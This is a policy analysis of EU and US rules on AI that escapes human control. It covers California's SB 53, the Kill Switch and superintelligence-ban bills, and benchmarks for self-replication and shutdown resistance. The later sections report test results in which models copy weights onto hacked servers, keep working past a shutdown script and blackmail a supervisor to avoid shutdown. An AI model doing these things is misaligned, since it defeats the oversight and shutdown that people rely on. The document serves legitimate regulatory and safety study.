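Withdrawing a model from the market works well if the model runs on its developer's servers, but poorly once users have downloaded the weights. Withdrawal does not reach copies elsewhere, so the Commission would have to act before the model escapes.

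### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, wrote that the office had previously been very cooperative and now expected providers to have their documents ready.

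The AI Office then turned to two developers whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during the summer. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the requests to leading developers covered outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The requests also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The example developer's outside testers tried to answer a similar question with 300 attempts.

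*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presented the incidents as a test of the new rules, and the Act's reach is disputed. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts testing beyond the Commission's powers. Legal experts in Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) also question how far those powers extend when models escape from tests.

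The Commission can reasonably argue that the rules apply before release to models that later reach the market. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks that stem from a model's development, and that would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The argument is much weaker for a model that never reaches the market, even if that model is more dangerous. Signatories of the Code have promised to manage risks throughout development in either case, but a voluntary promise cannot extend the Commission's legal powers.

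Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post, according to 高. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so his complaint may be about who heard first. The office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which should make it less dependent on developers' own accounts. As of early December, it appears to have taken no enforcement action against model providers beyond requesting information.

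### Companies that set their own thresholds

The main criticism of the Code is that it lets companies decide how much risk is too much. Companies already had their own safety frameworks, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares several of them with the Code, including version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025. That version includes a threshold for control. A model reaches it if it understands its situation and can act stealthily well enough that the company cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly "undermine human control".

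The cautious wording "cannot rule out" means the company must show that its model is safe. But the threshold has no number, and two careful testers could disagree about "significantly". It also measures something different from the replication test. The example model, which completes 16 of 20 tasks, might stay below this threshold if it copies itself openly. A model that hides its actions well could exceed the threshold even if it does not know how to rent a server.

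Vague thresholds are common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for the Canadian company Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

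The results were also poor on loss of control, where companies mostly described open research questions instead of safeguards. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, and often did not say who would make the final decision. Some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. If the example developer wrote its framework this way, it could release its model after a score of 16 out of 20, and nobody outside the company could show that it had broken a commitment.

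These scores measure companies' written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The study is better evidence that outsiders cannot hold companies to their frameworks than that the companies handle risks badly.

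Defenders of the Code can reply that it addresses many of these faults. It requires measurable tiers, a safety margin, a named person or group for each responsibility and, usually, outside evaluators. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard that may shape expectations elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicts that the Code will move companies towards safer practices. Another argument for letting companies write the thresholds is that they know their models best, and a test an official chose in 2025 could be out of date a year later.

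This reply is convincing only if the AI Office is willing to reject a weak threshold, and there is no public example of that yet. The Code does give the office a standard to apply, since it requires signatories' frameworks to be "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond the practices that providers generally accept. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that adopted the best practices its peers already use would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The office could therefore begin by asking each signatory why it has not adopted a safeguard that a competitor already uses.

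## American laws and bills on AI that escapes control

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. California has a statute on the most advanced models, and three bills in Congress deal directly with systems that escape human control. The four texts differ most in what they do after defining the problem.

| Text | Systems covered | Main consequence | Maximum penalty | Status |
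|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Published safety plans, incident reports | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The same | Government testing before release | None stated, but at least $1 million a day | In a Senate committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems developed with over $100 million worth of computing | A working off switch, government shutdown orders | $20 million a day | In a House committee |
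| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Systems that match or exceed people, among others | A ban on development and deployment | 20 years in prison | Unveiled in September 2026 |

The bills will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless Congress passes them first. Their sponsors could reintroduce them in the next Congress.

### Incident reports in California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first US frontier AI safety law and the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom had vetoed.

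Loss of control comes into the statute through its definition of catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or storage of one, will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It also has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

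- it gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

An agent that escapes its developer's control therefore legally poses a catastrophic risk only if the escape could cause harm on that scale. The single-incident condition could matter a good deal for agents that copy themselves. If 1,000 copies of an agent each did $5 million of damage to a different company, the total would be $5 billion, but the developer could argue that these were 1,000 separate incidents, each far below the threshold.

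Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they apply. The companies choose the thresholds, as they do under the EU's Code of Practice, and the statute sets no level of risk at which they must stop. The framework must also cover a developer's own use of its models, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer normally sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from this internal use every three months. The statute therefore covers more of a developer's internal activity than Canada's 2023 amendments did.

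Developers must also report critical safety incidents. An exfiltration of model weights counts if it results in death or bodily injury, and so does a loss of control that causes either. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true counts as well. The remaining category concerns evading monitoring and is the only one that needs no victim. It has four elements:

1. the model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer";
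2. it does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
3. this happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior";
4. the manner of it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

These qualifying words exclude deception of anyone other than the developer. If a bank's coding agent hides its commands from the bank's own monitors, the developer has nothing to report under this category. The words also exclude open defiance. If an agent edits its shutdown script and records the edit in its log, it has deceived nobody, and the loss of control is not reportable until someone is hurt.

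The exclusion for evaluations applies only to tests designed to bring out deception, so it does not cover a model that deceives its developer during a test of programming skill. The developer could still rely on the last element, which requires that the deception make a catastrophe, as defined by the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, materially more likely. A model that hides a failed test to get a better score probably does not meet that requirement. The developer judges this first, and has an obvious reason to conclude that there is nothing to report.

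If a model uploaded its own weights to a rented server and nobody was hurt, a signatory of the EU's Code would have five days to report the escape. A developer in California would have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer while escaping and had demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a draft for the U.S. House of Representatives, would close much of this gap. It keeps California's wording on deception but also lists exfiltration and loss of control as reportable incidents, without requiring an injury.

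California's law gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so Californians will learn fairly little from them, though the state's emergency office will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

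Only the state's attorney general can sue for the $1 million penalty, and only against developers above the revenue threshold. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the statute sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. By comparison, the EU's maximum fine for a model provider is at least €15 million.

The compute threshold is also out of date. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 operations, but most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 stayed below that, according to a December disclosure by its co-founder Sam McCandlish. Developers do not have to report an incident with one of those models, however serious, although the statute encourages them to. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition, and must consider whether outsiders could verify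 a new one. The legislature would then have to act on the recommendation.

### Testing by the Department of Energy

On the day that Newsom signed SB 53, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. Its definition of loss of control is the broadest of the four. A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of the following:

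- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators have set;
- alters its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals other than the intended ones;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

Only the last item in the list mentions harm. A defence lawyer might argue that the word "otherwise" makes harm a condition of every item, but the more natural reading is that the other items don't require it. On that reading, a chatbot that ignores an instruction to answer in French has produced a loss-of-control scenario.

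The bill also defines "scheming behavior" as behaviour aimed at deceiving human designers or operators. Its examples are a system that hides "its true capabilities and objectives" and one that attempts to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. Because the definition includes deceiving operators, it covers the bank's coding agent, which California's deception clause does not cover. It is less clear whether an agent that openly edits its shutdown script is scheming, since it deceives nobody, but the script would still fall under the longer list's item on shutdown mechanisms.

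The bill uses these definitions only to specify what testers should look for, though they would cause serious problems in a criminal ban. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a programme that measures how likely each advanced system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss-of-control scenarios, scheming, threats to critical infrastructure and several other dangers, as well as attempts at any of them. A model's failed attempt to copy itself out of a test network would therefore count.

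The programme would measure propensity, as the term is used above, though its testers would also look for capabilities. They would try to break through a model's safeguards with techniques at least as good as those real attackers are likely to use. Where feasible, independent assessors would run their own classified tests, some of them blind. Each developer would then receive a formal report on the risks.

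Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, if the energy secretary asked, hand over their code, training data and weights. A developer that refused to take part, or released a model without meeting these duties, would be breaking the law and face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Unusually, the bill sets no maximum fine.

However, the bill doesn't require models to pass the tests. A developer that cooperated with testing could sell its model immediately afterwards, even if the model had schemed in every test. The developer also wouldn't have to report a loss of control after release. The bill's stated purpose is to collect evidence for Congress. Within 360 days the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, covering standards, certification and licensing, based on test results about behaviours such as scheming and self-replication.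 The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Testing first is sensible if nobody yet knows where to set a capability threshold. Otherwise a ban may cover too much, as with the 2023 Canadian brief, whose clauses might have banned poker programs and pension managers. An advocate of a ban could object that companies would keep releasing more capable models while the department studied the previous ones, and that a single escape might make the study pointless. The bill addresses neither objection, except through the recommended "containment protocols" that the programme would write.

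Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Canada's 2023 amendments would have let cabinet change the schedule of high-impact uses by itself. The American bill would give Congress much tighter control, but the compute threshold could stay at 10^26 for years. PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists the bill as still with the Senate's commerce committee, which received it the day it was introduced.

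### Shutdown orders

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill as H.R. 9917 and its status as in committee.

The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to stop a system from answering, cut off its users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down entirely. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from covered systems and offer them as a hosted service or through a programming interface. A company that only publishes weights for others to download, and so cannot switch off its users' copies, would be exempt under this definition.

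A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. If an hour on an Nvidia A100 processor costs $1, $100 million buys 100 million hours, or about 1.1 × 10^26 operations at full speed, which is close to California's threshold. If the price falls to 50 cents, the same money buys twice as many operations, so the threshold rises as computing gets cheaper. Tessari L'Allié wanted regulators to keep lowering the threshold instead. The bill requires the secretary of homeland security to update the definitions every year, and the secretary could use this power to correct for falling prices.

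Four kinds of "covered incident" would trigger the bill's other duties. None of them counts if it happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
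- a loss-of-control scenario.

This list includes shutdown resistance and evading monitoring, and neither requires anyone to be hurt. The bank's agent would qualify if its model was large enough. The item on sabotage does not specify that the AI system must do the sabotaging, so an employee who disabled the off switch might also cause a covered incident.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario more narrowly than the Senate's version. The system must pursue "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". Examples include a system disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, altering safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Gaining such access is an early step towards self-exfiltration, so a company might have to report an escape before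 the model had copied anything.

The word "goal", though, makes it unclear whether the definition covers an agent that pursues its assigned goal by unapproved means. Suppose a hosting company tells an agent to repair 500 websites by morning, and the agent starts 20 unauthorised copies of itself to finish on time. The examples suggest that unapproved means can be enough to meet the definition, because an agent might alter a safety restriction in order to do its job. The opening words of the definition suggest that they are not enough, and the bill never mentions copying.

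If a covered incident occurred, the homeland security secretary could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The secretary would first have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to save the weights and activity records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed the order, which the government would then verify. Saving the weights preserves evidence of what went wrong, but the moratorium in the Canadian brief would have made it illegal to keep them.

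Appeals would not delay an order. The company could ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The company would also have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to decide, with silence counting as refusal. At the maximum penalty of $20 million a day, a company that ignored the order for those seven days could owe $140 million. For other violations, such as having no working off switch, the maximum would be $2 million a day.

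The sponsors describe this power more broadly than the bill does. The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents it as authority over a system "that can cause catastrophic harm", which sounds like a capability threshold. It also mentions two Anthropic models whose hacking ability led the Commerce Department to "awkwardly use an export law" against them. Under the bill's text, ability alone would not justify an emergency order, because the secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred". The bill's rules on off switches could require companies to respond earlier, on evidence of a credible risk, by slowing a system down or disabling one of its capabilities.

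The American bill would require an off switch for leading coding agents, which EU law does not. The EU's requirement for a stop function depends on a system's intended use, and coding agents fall outside it. The bill's requirement depends on a system's cost and its maker's revenue, so it would apply however customers used the agents. Neither requirement helps once a copy of the system is running elsewhere.

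Lieu and Moran argue that no law requires the makers of the most powerful models to be able to intervene when one misbehaves. Among their supporters, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, expects developers who can monitor and stop their agents to "ship faster" and win customers in riskier markets. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, pointed to controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. The bill would not count those tests as incidents, which is probably right, since developers would run fewer tests if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown order.

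The strongest opposition may come from abroad, because an American shutdown order would also cut off a model's foreign users. The day before the bill was introduced, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Other governments had become wary after the White House abruptly restricted new models. In August, Lieu said that Congress needed to pass the bill "this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

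### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the only outright ban of the four on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the legislation on 23 September. It would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as a system that either "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over a broad range of domains or tasks, or has "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

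Without the words about easy modification, a developer could train a model to refuse certain tasks and argue that it no longer exhibited the ability, even though a customer might restore the ability in an afternoon. The EU's 2026 bans on sexual deepfakes address the same problem with a test of what a system can produce without "significant technical modification". The American wording doesn't specify for whom the modification must be easy. A leading laboratory could probably make a mediocre model a much better agent within days by giving it better tools and more time to reason, but a student could not. The definition might therefore ban a model because of what its most skilful user could build with it.

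The main objection to the definition is that it includes systems that only "match" people, and human-level intelligence falls short of superintelligence in the usual sense. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and other reporters described the bill as covering systems that exceed human ability. But the sponsors' summary is better evidence of their intention, and its wording closely follows Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which also uses "match or exceed".

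In Hawley and Blumenthal's earlier bill, the phrase is only one of three conditions for a superintelligence. The AI must also be able to work autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly evade human control. It must match people across "most" domains or tasks, while Sanders and Casar require "a broad range". Sanders and Casar's definition is therefore considerably easier to meet, and it leads to a ban, whereas the earlier bill only requires study of the subject.

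The ban's scope depends on which humans and which tasks are used as the standard. The leading models of 2026 already match most adults at programming, translation, mathematics and exam questions. If those tasks count as a broad range, the ban covers products with hundreds of millions of users. If the standard is the best expert in each field, or if the range has to include physical work and running a company for a year, the ban probably doesn't cover any current system.

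The rest of the proposal favours a narrow reading. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then submit plans before development and need approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If every human-level system were illegal, the department would have few advanced systems left to approve. Casar also said the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs". A court could consider the bill's structure, but amending the bill to delete "match or" would be safer.

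The second half of the definition is hard to test. An evaluator can ask an agent to copy itself to a rented server, but cannot directly test whether it could disempower humanity. The evidence would have to come from component skills such as hacking, persuasion and self-replication, and experts would disagree about how many of them would be enough. A developer could also dispute the word "undermining". A model that writes effective propaganda might undermine a government without coming close to disempowering humanity, and the summary's wording suggests that it would have to do both.

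### Dangerous abilities that fall short of superintelligence

The bill treats abilities such as shutdown resistance separately, and its sponsors have described that treatment in different ways. The summary mentions them only among the tasks of the new department, which would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities like subverting shutdown commands" or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The earlier press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, includes systems with these abilities in the ban itself, alongside systems that surpass human intelligence or could overthrow governments.

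Roll Call's report supports the press release. When the sponsors unveiled the bill, Casar highlighted its ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. All three are also in Tessari L'Allié's 2023 list, so on this reading the bill is the closest American counterpart to the Canadian brief.

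The accounts may be compatible, because the press release also says the department would supervise removal. A system might be illegal while it had the ability and become legal once its developer had removed it under supervision. The difference between a ban and a removal requirement still matters for a company whose agent edits its own shutdown script in a test. Under a ban, the company has developed an illegal system and may face prosecution, whereas a removal requirement lets it retrain the agent under the department's supervision and keep the rest of its work.

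Removal would be difficult under either reading. An agent edits a shutdown script with the same skills it uses to edit any other script, so a developer could hardly remove the ability to do the first without damaging the ability to do the second. The developer could train the agent to refuse, but the ability would remain, and someone else might easily train the refusal away. The ability to deceive would be even harder to remove, since a model that can write a convincing villain in a novel can write a convincing lie. A department that took "removal" literally might never be able to certify a capable model. It would probably have to accept evidence that an agent rarely used the ability and that safeguards worked when it did, which is roughly the standard already in the EU's Code.

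### Penalties and the sponsors' case

People who tried to violate or circumvent the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves them. The summary compares this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Canada's failed Act would have allowed a maximum prison sentence of five years less a day, and only after someone had been seriously harmed.

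In American criminal law, an attempt normally requires intent. If the penalties depend on the word "attempt", they would not apply to a developer whose model was more capable than the developer had expected, at least until the developer found out and carried on. Prosecutors might rely more on the pause than on the definition of superintelligence, much as they would probably have relied on the compute threshold under the Canadian brief. To show that a company broke the pause, they would need to prove that it kept developing an advanced system.

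In their press release, the sponsors argue partly from promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if a system became too dangerous to operate safely, and from a similar 2023 promise by Anthropic. They accuse all three companies of taking no meaningful steps to back these up. Casar objects more generally to commitments that rest on each company's own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry". Critics make the same complaint about the EU's Code. Sanders called it irresponsible to let companies build more advanced systems when their leaders acknowledge that they are losing control of the existing ones.

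Cappelletti reports that current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer said existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. He called a ban on developing superintelligence a positive change "for the foreseeable future", but that claim is too weak to justify the bill's permanent prohibition.

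The usual objection to an American ban is that it would hand the lead to China. President Donald Trump made a version of this argument at the United Nations the day before the sponsors unveiled the bill, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would make it American policy to seek such agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, but the domestic pause would take effect even without an agreement. Tessari L'Allié took a different view for Canada in 2025, putting a global agreement first. His reasoning applies less to the United States, because a pause there would stop most of the world's leading developers, while a pause in Canada would stop almost none.

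Even some advocates of AI safety think the proposed ban goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act in July and urged Congress to act on it quickly. In September he credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously, but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". Cappelletti thinks the ban is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

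## Tests for self-replication and refusal to shut down

A regulator can enforce a capability threshold only if a test shows which systems have crossed it. The EU's Code of Practice and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill rely on such tests, and prosecutors would have needed them under most clauses of the 2023 Canadian brief. Researchers have tested several generations of models for self-replication and shutdown resistance. These tests can show that a system has an ability, but they are much worse at showing that it lacks one or at measuring how often it would use one unprompted.

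### Testing the steps separately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a benchmark called RepliBench in 2025. It divides self-replication into four groups of tasks:

- obtaining a model's weights;
- obtaining money and computing power, for example by passing an identity check or buying time from a cloud provider;
- installing and starting a copy on a new machine;
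- keeping access to that machine.

RepliBench has 20 families of tasks, and a model passes a task if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on this measure in 15 of the 20 families. The measure is lenient, since a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of attempts has a 52 per cent chance of passing. This makes sense for a dangerous ability, because an agent that fails nine times can try again if nobody has noticed.

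UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy on a new machine and keep access to it. UK AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory, where an agent would have to complete all the steps in sequence undetected. It cautioned that even a perfect score would not show that a model could actually replicate or that it would try.

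Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), combines agents' results into a single replication score. Its tests revealed significant obstacles to lasting replication, such as models' difficulty retaining context.

An average can mislead, although a single score is convenient for a statute. A model that scores 100 per cent in three of RepliBench's groups and zero in the fourth cannot replicate, yet its average of 75 per cent is higher than that of a model that scores 60 per cent in every group and might be able to replicate.

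### Testing the whole chain

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published results for the complete sequence. They told each agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered requests.

| Model | Successes | Share of runs without a refusal | Share of all runs |
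|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

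Claude Opus 4.5 completed the early steps of self-replication far more often than the whole process. In all 37 runs without a refusal, it took full control of the server and found the model's files, so a test of only those steps would have given it a perfect score. It copied the weights in 32 runs and started the software in 26, but the copy responded in only 6.

Small improvements at each step can greatly increase an agent's chance of completing a whole task. If the steps are independent, an agent that completes each of eight steps 90 per cent of the time finishes all eight in 43 per cent of runs. At 98 per cent per step, it finishes in 85 per cent. This helps explain the jump from 16 to 81 per cent between two Claude models released three months apart, and regulators should not expect much warning before the next jump.

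The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them Qwen3.5's weights to copy. Their results therefore don't strictly measure self-replication. They do show that Claude Opus 4.6 can install a model on someone else's server, which is most of the skill it would need if it ever obtained its own weights. A defence lawyer could still argue that it had never copied itself. The Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, did copy themselves. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from its first machine to three more in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, before the researchers ended the experiment.

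The conditions favoured the agents. Each server had one simple flaw, no defences and enough computing power to run the copy, and the instructions named the target. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers on the open internet is probably the main obstacle to replication in practice. A developer could reasonably ask for a statutory test with a defended target, but that test would clear an agent that could still spread through badly run networks.

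### Copying that nobody requested

These experiments measure capability, since the researchers asked the systems to copy themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test of propensity, in which agents manage services on a group of servers and may face sustained heavy demand or too few resources. Their instructions never mention replication. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) reports on more than 20 agents under similar operational pressure. According to Air and colleagues' summary of the results, over half of the models tried to replicate.

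AISI, by contrast, had found no evidence of spontaneous attempts by December 2025. The difference may lie partly in what counts as self-replication. Server management software routinely starts extra copies of a program when demand rises, and an operator may well want an agent to do the same. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* therefore also measures the frequency and severity of uncontrolled replication, and concludes that the success rate is a poor proxy for the risk. A statute that counted every unrequested copy would treat an agent that added one copy during a busy hour the same as one that filled the whole system with copies.

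An agent's circumstances can greatly change how often it exfiltrates its weights. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus did so in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after further training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the control condition was 0.5 per cent. The model's technical skill was presumably about the same in both conditions, but its propensity to exfiltrate its weights was 70 to 160 times higher in the first.

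Autonomous resource acquisition has no comparable end-to-end test. RepliBench tests whether agents can buy computing power, but only when instructed to. UK AISI reports one unprompted example, from a cybersecurity test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. This arguably counts as resource acquisition because nobody had told the model to use that service, but one case can't show how often such behaviour occurs.

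*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

### How the wording changes shutdown rates

The best-known shutdown experiment comes from Schlatter and colleagues, also at Palisade Research. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes it in detail. Thirteen models had to solve a list of mathematics problems, running a command to receive each new one. Partway through, a notice warned them that running the command again would trigger a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered further problems.

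OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. The researchers then changed the instructions:

- When they told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.
- When they added that this applied even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs.
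- When they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4 resisted in 2 per cent.

One interpretation is that the models have something like a drive to survive. Such a drive would follow from the theoretical argument in the Canadian brief. Thorstad, however, finds the high initial rates unsurprising because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and had given them no reason to think that a shutdown would do anything but interrupt it.

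Later tests at Google DeepMind support the second interpretation. When researchers told three leading models how to shut themselves down (by continuing to request problems), the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models they were being shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If the models had a drive to survive, that message should have increased their resistance.

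In another experiment that Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Because the model learned of the plan from other people's emails, an ambiguous order to stop is a poor explanation for the blackmail, but the episode does not establish a general drive to preserve itself either. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) makes a similar point about a much simpler test, in which a small model chooses between "keep" and "stop". Choosing "keep" counts as avoiding shutdown, but does not show that the model has a motive to preserve itself.

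Thorstad also objects that the Palisade study covered a single task with nothing harmful at stake, and that most of the resistance to shutdown came from one model. He argues that most of the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That seems fair for models with clear instructions about shutdown. It is less reassuring about ordinary use, because a customer who asks an agent to finish some accounts is unlikely to mention shutdown.

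The dispute about motives hardly matters for a ban on capability, because a model that keeps working after the script should have stopped it has shown some ability to avoid shutdown. If the ban is on propensity, however, the wording of the test could decide the case. GPT-5 would fail almost any limit under the original instructions and pass under the first revision. The developer could build the revised wording into the product's standing instructions, an easy remedy that a law ought to encourage, but a customer with access to those instructions could remove it.

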